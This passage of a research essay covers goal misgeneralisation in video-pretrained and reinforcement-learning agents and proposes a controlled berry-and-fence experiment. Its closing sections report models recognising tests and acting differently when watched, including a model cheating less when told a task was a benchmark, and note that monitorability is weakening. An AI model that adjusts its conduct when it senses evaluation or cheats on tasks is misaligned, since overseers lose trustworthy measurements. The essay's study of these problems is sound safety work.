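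Minimax regret therefore replaces one problem with two others: generating the unusual situations and specifying a reward that is still correct in them. For generating the situations, the paper mentions simulators and learned world models. A video learner could use the method when it trains with rewards, but not while it copies recordings. The footage has no scores from which to calculate regret, and nobody can change the recorded situation to see what the person would have done.

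### Forecasting goals from an agent's training

The experiments with coins and cheese show that agents can learn the wrong goal, but they don't give a general way to predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this for agents trained on one goal and then, in most cases, on another.

Brown and Young trained agents to move through mazes of 8 by 8 squares, seen as images. Each maze contained a goal object, which was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which gave 108 agents for the first analysis. The second analysis had 298 because it included agents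 whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no points.

Brown and Young tested what the agents had learned to pursue by placing two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairs, including pairs with objects of a new colour or shape. Training had never rewarded an agent for choosing consistently between such objects, so the choices might have been erratic.

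They were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the Bradley–Terry formula, familiar from reward models, for the probability that the agent picks object A over object B:

σ(score(A) − score(B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how coherent the preferences are, not how well they can be predicted from training, because the scores come from observing the trained agent.

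Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the most influence. Black had the least, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. But the pattern depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. In the earlier maze experiments, an agent trained on a yellow line preferred colour to shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A general rule that networks prefer shape, or that they prefer colour, is therefore too crude for forecasting.

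Goals learned early persisted through later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had never rewarded either. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and produced a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross learned to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

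### The arithmetic of an old goal

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the goal's total to a fixed level, after which there is little left to learn. If *w* holds the agent's current values and φ lists the goal's features, with a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for the rest, the new values are

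w′ = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

Here 1/τ is the value to which training raises the goal, and φ · Sw is the goal's current value. The matrix *S* describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. Training still has to add the difference between the two values, and the rest of the formula divides that difference among the features.

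An illustration with simple invented settings shows why an old goal can survive. Let *S* be the identity, so that the network learns all features equally well and none affects another. Let all values start at zero, and let 1/τ be 4. The agent trains first on a red cross, then on a blue cross:

| Stage | Red | Cross | Blue | Worth of red cross | Worth of blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
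| After training on the red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After training on the blue cross | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

In the second stage, the blue cross is already worth 2 because it is a cross. Training adds only the missing 2, half to "cross" and half to "blue". The increase to "cross" also makes the red cross more valuable, and nothing in the second stage reduces the value of "red". If the agent later meets both objects, it picks the red cross with probability σ(5 − 4), or about 73%. An agent trained only on the blue cross would pick the blue one about 88% of the time.

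The agent would look entirely successful during the second stage, because the mazes in that stage never contain a red cross. The invented settings exaggerate the effect somewhat. With the settings Brown and Young fitted to their agents, where 1/τ is about 1.4 and crosses count for more than colours, the same formula gives the agent about a 62% chance of picking the old goal.

The full model's 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, are the 55 entries of *S*, τ and a common starting value. Given only an agent's training history, the model identified which object the agent would reach more often in 87.7% of the clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They had used the same agents to fit the parameters, but the error hardly rose when they held out a quarter of the training histories.

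They also fitted the model to agents with one goal and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. Its error was about half that of a forecast that gave every outcome equal odds. This comes close to what predictable steering requires, since the model predicted the effect of a kind of training it had no data on.

A version of the model that used only the last goal scored 77.3%, compared with 87.7% for the full model. A version that left out the order of the goals scored 87.1%, almost the same as the full model. An agent's first goal therefore matters a good deal, but the order matters mainly when the goals share a feature.

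The forecasts depend on a very simple setting. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training algorithm, with a single run for each training history, and every goal combined one colour and one shape. A developer would have to find equivalents of colour and shape for an agent that edits documents or cleans kitchens before a table like *S* could be useful. Both training stages also used rewards and lasted equally long, whereas a video learner first copies people for a very long time and then gets rewards or corrections for a much shorter time. Habits from the first stage might be even harder to displace in such a learner, but the model has not been fitted to any agent trained that way.

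### The villager under the leaves

The finding most relevant to video pretraining concerns VPT, a Minecraft agent that learned from web video before it trained with rewards. Image networks often recognise objects by misleading features, so Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked in *Interpretability in Action* whether VPT would attack a villager, a peaceful character in the game, that looked a little like a tree.

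The researchers first tested VPT on villagers who happened to be standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked them, but they ran away and it stopped attacking. The researchers then used invisible barriers to hold a villager in brown clothes in place, and put leaves and logs above his head. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT killed him, which takes about 20 punches.

The researchers describe this setting as contrived, but the agent competently found its target, walked up to it and struck it repeatedly, as it does with trees. STEVE-1, the version of VPT that follows instructions, may have a similar weakness, since Jucys and colleagues easily got it to chop up village houses. But they studied only one trained copy of VPT, and another copy trained from different random starting values might behave differently.

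They also tried a simple remedy, letting the agent attack only when it gave that action a probability of at least 99%. In a preliminary test, VPT left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe. But the rule also stopped it from digging through the grass, so it got stuck and couldn't complete its task.

Another of their tests shows how easily a developer could miss rare behaviour. When VPT started with enough logs for a crafting table, it picked them up in its inventory, dropped them and went off to chop trees. The researchers saw this on the first attempt, before they had started recording, and needed more than 500 further episodes to see it again.

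### A wrong goal or a mistaken tree?

Jucys and colleagues call the attack goal misgeneralisation, but they also write that VPT mistook the villager for a tree, which is a different diagnosis. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally define goal misgeneralisation for an agent whose beliefs about the world are correct and whose values alone differ from those of the intended agent. By that definition, an agent that wants wood and mistakes a villager for a tree trunk has made an error of perception rather than shown goal misgeneralisation.

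Some of VPT's behaviour supports this reading. It didn't chase villagers who fled, as an agent that had learned to hunt them presumably would have. In tests with two villagers under leaves, it usually attacked one of them, but in several runs it ignored both and ran to real trees further away.

Nobody knows whether VPT has a concept of a tree that it could misapply. It may have learned only to approach and hit brown columns under leaves, which would have led it to trees throughout training, just as going right led the CoinRun agent to the coin. On this reading, the villager is not a mistake, because he is what the agent learned to look for. The CoinRun result has the same ambiguity. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that the agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. The maze network is a clearer case because its internal activity tracks the cheese,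 yet it still heads for the corner in some mazes.

The failed remedy showed that the network responded differently to the villager than to a real tree. In front of a tree, VPT often gives attacking a probability above 99.99%, yet the 99% rule was enough to protect the villager. The network may have registered something unlike a tree, or the villager may only have been a poorer match for the same pattern. To tell which, researchers would need to find out whether the network's activity identifies the villager as a villager while it is attacking him.

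Whether the cause is a perceptual error or a wrong goal affects what a developer should do. Better vision, which might come with more video, would correct a perceptual error but not a wrong goal. But even perfect vision would not have given VPT a reason to spare villagers. It was rewarded for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, so killing a villager carried no penalty except lost time. It would have had no reason to hit a villager either, though that might change if he stood between the agent and a tree.

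### Robots that reach for the old place

Recent studies of robot policies trained on demonstrations come closer to separating perception from goals. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the object that a robot was supposed to pick up and recorded where its gripper first closed. Five of six vision-language-action models almost always reached for the place where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

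The researchers then examined which parts of the image the models linked to the object's name. In π0.5, this attention followed the object to its new position. After they moved a wine bottle, for example, the share of attention on it rose from 0% to 30%, so the network had evidently located it. In two related models, π0 and π0-FAST, the attention did not follow the bottle, and their failures look more like errors of perception.

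In π0.5, the instruction influences movement by two routes. On one, the network uses the name to find the object in the image and passes the result to the part that generates movements. On the other, that part reads the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn and, using a stricter count, recorded how often the arm reached the moved object:

| Change to π0.5 | Reached the moved object (of 200 attempts) |
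|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

So the network was already using its visual input, but the direct route pulled the arm back to the old position. With the object in its usual position, π0.5 succeeded in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route. A test in familiar scenes would not have revealed the conflict, because both routes led the arm to the same spot.

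Strengthening the first route and suppressing the second, without retraining, raised task success on a standard benchmark from 16.6% to 40.8% when objects had been moved. This worked better than Jucys and colleagues' threshold because Zhang and colleagues had found the two competing influences before they intervened.

Many such failures look more like habits than the pursuit of a goal, and it would be a stretch to say that π0.5 has the goal of reaching a particular place. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot policy that made the movements for grasping a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers had removed the bottle. In tests for *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robot that was told to fetch tomato sauce made the movement for butter instead. An agent that closes its gripper on nothing moves smoothly but is hardly pursuing a goal competently.

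Imitation can also fail without leaving any coherent behaviour. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tests policies that imitated experts whose actions depended on a factor the policies could not observe. When this factor changed, success fell to nearly zero for every ordinary imitation method. This was a loss of ability, but a low score alone would not distinguish it from a wrong goal.

### What the experiments leave out

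VPT is the only one of these agents that learned from large amounts of ordinary video. The agents in CoinRun and the mazes learned from rewards alone, and the robot policies started from models of images and text. Jucys and colleagues tested VPT only after its training with rewards, so the attack on the villager could come from the videos, the rewards or both. Running the same test on the cloned policy would help distinguish these causes, but they don't report doing so.

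There still appears to be no published experiment that varies only the video pretraining and measures which of two goals an agent then pursues in a new situation. The work from 2025 and 2026 includes better theory, forecasts for agents trained with rewards, and a close look at robots trained on demonstrations.

The existing results suggest reasons to expect either outcome. Millions of hours of video show people pursuing the same things in very different places, so the footage may already contain the kind of exception that CoinRun lacked until researchers moved the coin. But behaviour cloning minimises an average error, just as ordinary reinforcement learning maximises an average reward. If only one frame in 100,000 shows such an exception, a policy can ignore those frames and still predict people's actions almost perfectly.

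## How a controlled test could be built

No experiment has yet varied only the video and then tested which of two goals an agent pursues in new situations. The design proposed below would do this by combining methods that researchers have already used separately. It also tests whether the agent can learn new skills, because Standard Intelligence's claim about alignment is about agents that can.

### The proposed experiment

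Suppose developers want an agent to gather berries, except those behind another character's fence. During alignment training, the fenced berries are always red and the others blue. The agent could learn to avoid fenced berries, as intended, or to avoid red ones. Developers could find out which it learned by offering it a red berry outside the fence and a blue one inside.

The experiment would have eight steps:

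1. A language model writes a few hundred small games with known rules. Some rules, such as magnets that pull objects around, appear only in games that the researchers hold back for testing.
2. Scripted players play the other games. The researchers log each player's goal but hide it from the learner.
3. The researchers pretrain agents on the video alone, apart from a small sample with recorded key presses that they use to train a labeller.
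4. They let the agents play the held-back games repeatedly and check that they get better at them.
5. They apply one alignment method, such as training on comparisons between attempts, to teach the rule about fences.
6. Forecasters publish the probability of each choice in each test world.
7. The agents play the test worlds, which differ more and more from training.
8. The researchers repeat everything with larger networks and more video.

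Three groups of agents would share the same network and the same later training, including alignment training. The first would see no video. The second would see video of players with many different goals, some of whom respect fences. The third would see the same number of hours of players who grab everything within reach. If the third group still reached over fences more often than the other two after alignment training, the video would be the cause.

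Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, have already done most of the first two steps for another purpose. They gave a coding agent a description of a skill, such as shooting or dodging, and the agent wrote a game, a program that checks whether a player has completed the task, and a scripted player that can complete it. Some tasks came in pairs with the same scene but different targets. In one pair, the first task is to hit all the red targets and the second is to hit all the blue ones, and hitting the wrong colour has to count as failure.

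Each game also had to pass automatic checks before its recordings entered the training data. The scripted player had to succeed in at least 95% of test runs. Players that stood still, only walked forward, pressed random keys or pursued the other task's target had to fail nearly every time. The berry experiment would need the same checks, since we can learn little from an agent's choice of berry if it could have reached that berry by accident.

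Liu and colleagues' scripted players read the positions of objects directly from the game's internal state, so they never have to look for anything. Recordings of them would have the same gap as videos of people in their own kitchens. Some players would have to work only from what is on the screen, so that the video includes searching and failed attempts.

Other published tools could supply the rest of the test. In *PlayTrain* (2026), a language model writes games in JavaScript and can revise an existing game into a test variant on request. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) presents Labyrinth, a set of mazes that lets researchers verify that training and test settings differ, and provides the best action at every point. *Apprentice* (2026) uses rule-based experts to produce recordings and to judge an agent's individual steps. In the berry game,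 one such expert could avoid fences and another could avoid red. Comparing the agent's moves with both would provide evidence about its goal even when it never reaches a berry.

### Checking that the agent learns

Step 4 determines whether the experiment involves general learners. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) let agents play 20 episodes in a row in each of 16,384 sampled environments. The berry agents could also play 20 episodes in a row in each held-back game, first with their memory intact and then with it erased after every episode. If an agent improves only when it keeps its memory, it must be learning about the new game as it plays.

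Video alone may not get any agent this far. In that case, the researchers could give every group the same amount of practice with rewards across many worlds, as DeepMind did in XLand. If only the groups with video then pass the test, or if they pass it with much less practice, that would be good evidence for video pretraining.

### Moving away from training

The test worlds would move away from the alignment training one level at a time:

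| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout | The fences and berries are in new places. |
| Appearance | Hedges replace the fences, and the berries have a different shape. |
| Combination of known rules | The berries are across a river, which the agent knows from other games. |
| Rule | Magnets pull the berries around. |
| Game | The agent collects red and blue tools in a workshop, and some of them lie on another character's bench. |

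Each level needs two versions. In the first, everything off limits is red, as in training, so avoiding red and avoiding what is off limits lead to the same choice, and the results measure ability. In the second, the colours are swapped, so the two goals lead to different choices. Without the first version, a poor result in an unfamiliar world could just mean that the agent lacked the ability to complete the level.

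The forecasters could see the games, the players' goals and the comparisons used for alignment, but no test results. Some would work from the training history alone, as Brown and Young's formula does, while others could also inspect the finished agent. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) predicts from an agent's weights how well it will do in new levels, and checks the predictions on 1,000 unseen mazes or 500 unseen CoinRun levels per agent. The method would need to be adapted to forecast goals instead of ability.

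### Separate scores for ability, goal and forecast

Every attempt in a world with swapped colours ends in one of three ways. The agent takes the permitted berry, takes the forbidden one, or takes neither before time runs out. The scores are

ability = 1 − p(neither) and goal = p(permitted) / (p(permitted) + p(forbidden)).

Two invented agents show why one success rate isn't enough:

| Result of 100 attempts | Agent A | Agent B |
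|---|---|---|
| Took the permitted berry | 45 | 45 |
| Took the forbidden berry | 5 | 45 |
| Took neither | 50 | 10 |
| Ability | 50% | 90% |
| Goal | 90% | 50% |

Both agents succeed 45% of the time. Agent A is clumsy but mostly respects the fence, while agent B is skilful and ignores it half the time. The researchers would also have to swap the berries' positions, so that a habit of going to the nearer one isn't mistaken for a goal.

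Predictable steering needs a third score. The usual measure of how far a forecast is from the results is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p · log(p / q),

where *p* is the observed share of each outcome, *q* is the forecast share and the sum runs over the three outcomes. A perfect forecast scores 0. Suppose an agent takes the permitted berry in 70% of attempts, the forbidden one in 20% and neither in 10%:

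| Forecast | Permitted | Forbidden | Neither | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful forecaster | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.02 |
| "It will do what it was last trained to do" | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.17 |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.30 |

The error is infinite if a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, so no forecaster can safely rule out an outcome. Because of chance, even a forecaster who knew the agent's true probabilities would have an average error of about 0.01 with three outcomes and 100 attempts.

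The test includes simple forecasts because beating random choice is easy. Brown and Young report an average error of 0.37 for random choice, 0.20 for a version of their model that used only the last goal trained, and 0.15 for the full model. Using the last goal alone therefore achieved about three quarters of the full model's improvement over random choice. Even scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.09, so the full model was not very far from the best a forecast of this type could do.

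Forecasts that look good on average can still be wrong in the cases that matter most. The researchers should also count how often agents took forbidden berries in worlds where the forecasters had put the chance below 5%. If this happened in much more than 5% of attempts, the forecasts would be unsafe to rely on.

### How many attempts, and how many agents

If an agent's true rate is near 50%, 100 attempts give a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish 50% from 80%, but not from 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points between two conditions, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of attempts in each condition has to be

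n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570,

or about 1,600. Brown and Young could manage with 100 attempts per pair of objects because they averaged over many pairs and agents.

The calculation accounts only for chance variation within one agent's attempts. Agents with the same training but different random starting values can also differ, and testing one of them for longer doesn't reveal this. Suppose their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and each agent makes 100 attempts. Detecting a 5-point effect of the video would then take about 80 agents per condition, and detecting a 20-point effect would take six or seven.

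Training would therefore probably limit the experiment more than testing would. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trained agents on simple games, and each training run took about four days on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, a condition with 80 agents would need about 320 card-days. A sensible first experiment would train a few agents per condition, measure how much they vary, and look for large effects.

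### Where to run it

Such a test could use newly written games or any of six kinds of existing environment. The existing ones include Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games that contains CoinRun; Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft; and XLand-MiniGrid, which adapts the idea of XLand to a grid world.

| Environment | Speed | Variety | Control over goals |
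|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Fast | Endless levels, but each game keeps its rules | Good: researchers can move objects and change rewards in the code |
| Craftax | Very fast, with many copies on one graphics processor | One rich game with new maps | Good for its built-in achievements; other goals need new code |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Very fast, for the same reason | Rules and goals change from task to task, but the pictures are very simple | Very good |
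| Commercial games behind a common interface | Slow | Rich graphics and many genres | Poor: researchers can't easily change the rules |
| Virtual desktops | About 500 attempts an hour per processor | Any software that runs on them | Good starting points, but each task needs its own check for success |
| Worlds generated by models such as Genie 3 | Slow | Almost any scene that a person can describe | Poor: nobody has a written list of the rules |
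| Games written by a language model | Depends on the game engine | New rules and scenes on request | Very good after automatic checks |

The figure for desktops is based on the speed of FDM-1's evaluation machines. Standard Intelligence says 42 of these can share one H100 processor, so one processor could run 1,600 attempts in about three hours. For commercial games, Magne and colleagues built an interface that controls a game's clock without changing the game's code. It works with many games, but people had to judge whether NitroGen had succeeded, which would be a lot of work for thousands of attempts.

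Simple worlds are faster to run and easier to control. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own grid worlds, similar to earlier Procgen tests, partly because this made it easier to generate and analyse special levels. But video of a grid world is so unlike video of a kitchen that results from it might be weak evidence about pretraining on real footage. The best plan is probably to train large numbers of agents in grids or simple JavaScript games, then repeat the most informative comparisons in generated 3D games.

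### The closest published experiments

Liu and colleagues trained their agent on 150 hours of scripted play from Minecraft and 41 games generated in Roblox. They then tested it on five Unreal Engine 5 games that were not in its gameplay data. It scored an average of 0.64 on the benchmark's scale, while the best policy trained on human play scored 0.36 with 1,600 hours of data. Scripted play in generated worlds can evidently teach skills that carry over to quite different games.

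But the agent started from a vision-language model and learned from recorded actions, so the result can't show what video contributes. It also receives only the current frame and the instruction, so it can't learn from its earlier attempts. The benchmarks measure success at the instructed task and don't separate ability from goals. The paired scenes could separate them, and researchers would only have to count how often the trained agent shoots the wrong colour in unfamiliar games.

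*Imagined Autocurricula* comes closer in another respect. It trained a world model on recorded play from 200 levels of each of several Procgen games, then trained agents inside that model and tested them on levels outside the recordings. One of the games was CoinRun, where moving the coin would have tested which goal the agents had learned, but the experiment measured only how well they performed on new levels.

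Standard Intelligence does not appear to have published results from its work on small versions of the problem, and its post on FDM-1 reports no test of steering.

### What could make the results misleading

The most likely disappointing result is that no small agent passes the test in step 4. The remaining steps would then only study how to steer ordinary policies, which is useful but doesn't address the claim about general learners. The language models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 would pass, and researchers could run the later steps on them for comparison, but they can't stand in for a video learner because they learned from enormous amounts of text.

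Scripted players are also much simpler than people. A script has one goal at a time, whereas a person gathering berries may also be tired, curious or showing off to an audience. A smaller set of recordings from people who agreed to pursue particular goals would show whether this affects the results. Another weakness is that the test can only detect rival goals that somebody thought of. For example, an agent that always goes to the berry nearest a corner would appear to have an inconsistent preference about fences.

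Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, as research on whether language models recognise tests illustrates. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to recognise tests grows with model size according to a power law, across four families of models. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) points out that the earlier work typically covered only one or two sizes per family. It tested more sizes and found that the signal is easiest to read in late layers of small models and in early layers of large ones, so a developer who relied on the best layer from a small model would look in the wrong place in a large one.

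The experiment should therefore include agents of at least four or five sizes, and forecasters should predict the largest agents' results using only results from the smaller ones. This would test whether small agents are informative about larger ones, at least within the range of sizes researchers can afford.

### When the agent recognises the test

Capable models may behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post analysing Anthropic's published results, notes that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5 contained internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. Anthropic gave little indication of how behaviour changed as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment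 because the model so often said it was being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative. The experiment added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

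*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and wrong descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may be compatible. Either way, forecasts that are accurate about tests could still be wrong about ordinary use.

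An agent trained only on game video has never read about AI evaluations and probably has no concept of them, but it could still react to superficial signs of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that smaller language models detect tests from the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reason that they are being tested. A small video agent might similarly behave differently in tests just because it rarely sees a berry on each side of a fence elsewhere.

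Mixing the test worlds into ordinary practice, without changing how they start or look, would reduce this risk. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* similarly tests a new language model on de-identified conversations from a recent deployment. Researchers could also train a simple classifier on the agent's internal activity to see whether it can distinguish test worlds from equally unfamiliar worlds without a conflict between goals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that such classifiers could tell tests from ordinary use in all six models it examined.

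These precautions may not be enough for larger agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The agents most likely to be general learners are therefore also the most likely to notice the test, which makes them the hardest to test reliably.

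### Which results would count

The forecasters and researchers should agree in advance on what each result would mean:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Video pretraining helps agents learn new skills | Agents with video improve faster in games with a new rule than agents without it | The advantage disappears as soon as the new rule matters |
| Video shapes an agent's goals | Groups with different video make different choices after the same alignment training | Their choices are the same once their abilities match |
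| The alignment method can't steer such agents predictably | Ability stays high in distant worlds, while forecasts do no better than the simple ones | Agents respect the fence at every distance, and the forecasters expected it |
| Small experiments are informative about larger agents | Forecasts based on small agents stay accurate for the largest | Errors grow with every increase in size |

Results could also be mixed. If agents took forbidden berries exactly as often as forecast, the method would have failed to align them, but developers would know where not to use it.

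No single result could settle the claim about alignment. If one method failed, another, such as training on rarer exceptions, might still succeed. A success would only show that the method works on agents far less capable than a person, whereas Standard Intelligence's claim is about human-level learners. The trend across agent sizes would be more informative than any single success or failure. If larger agents were better at learning new games but forecasts of their choices were less accurate, that would be the first direct experimental support for the company's concern.
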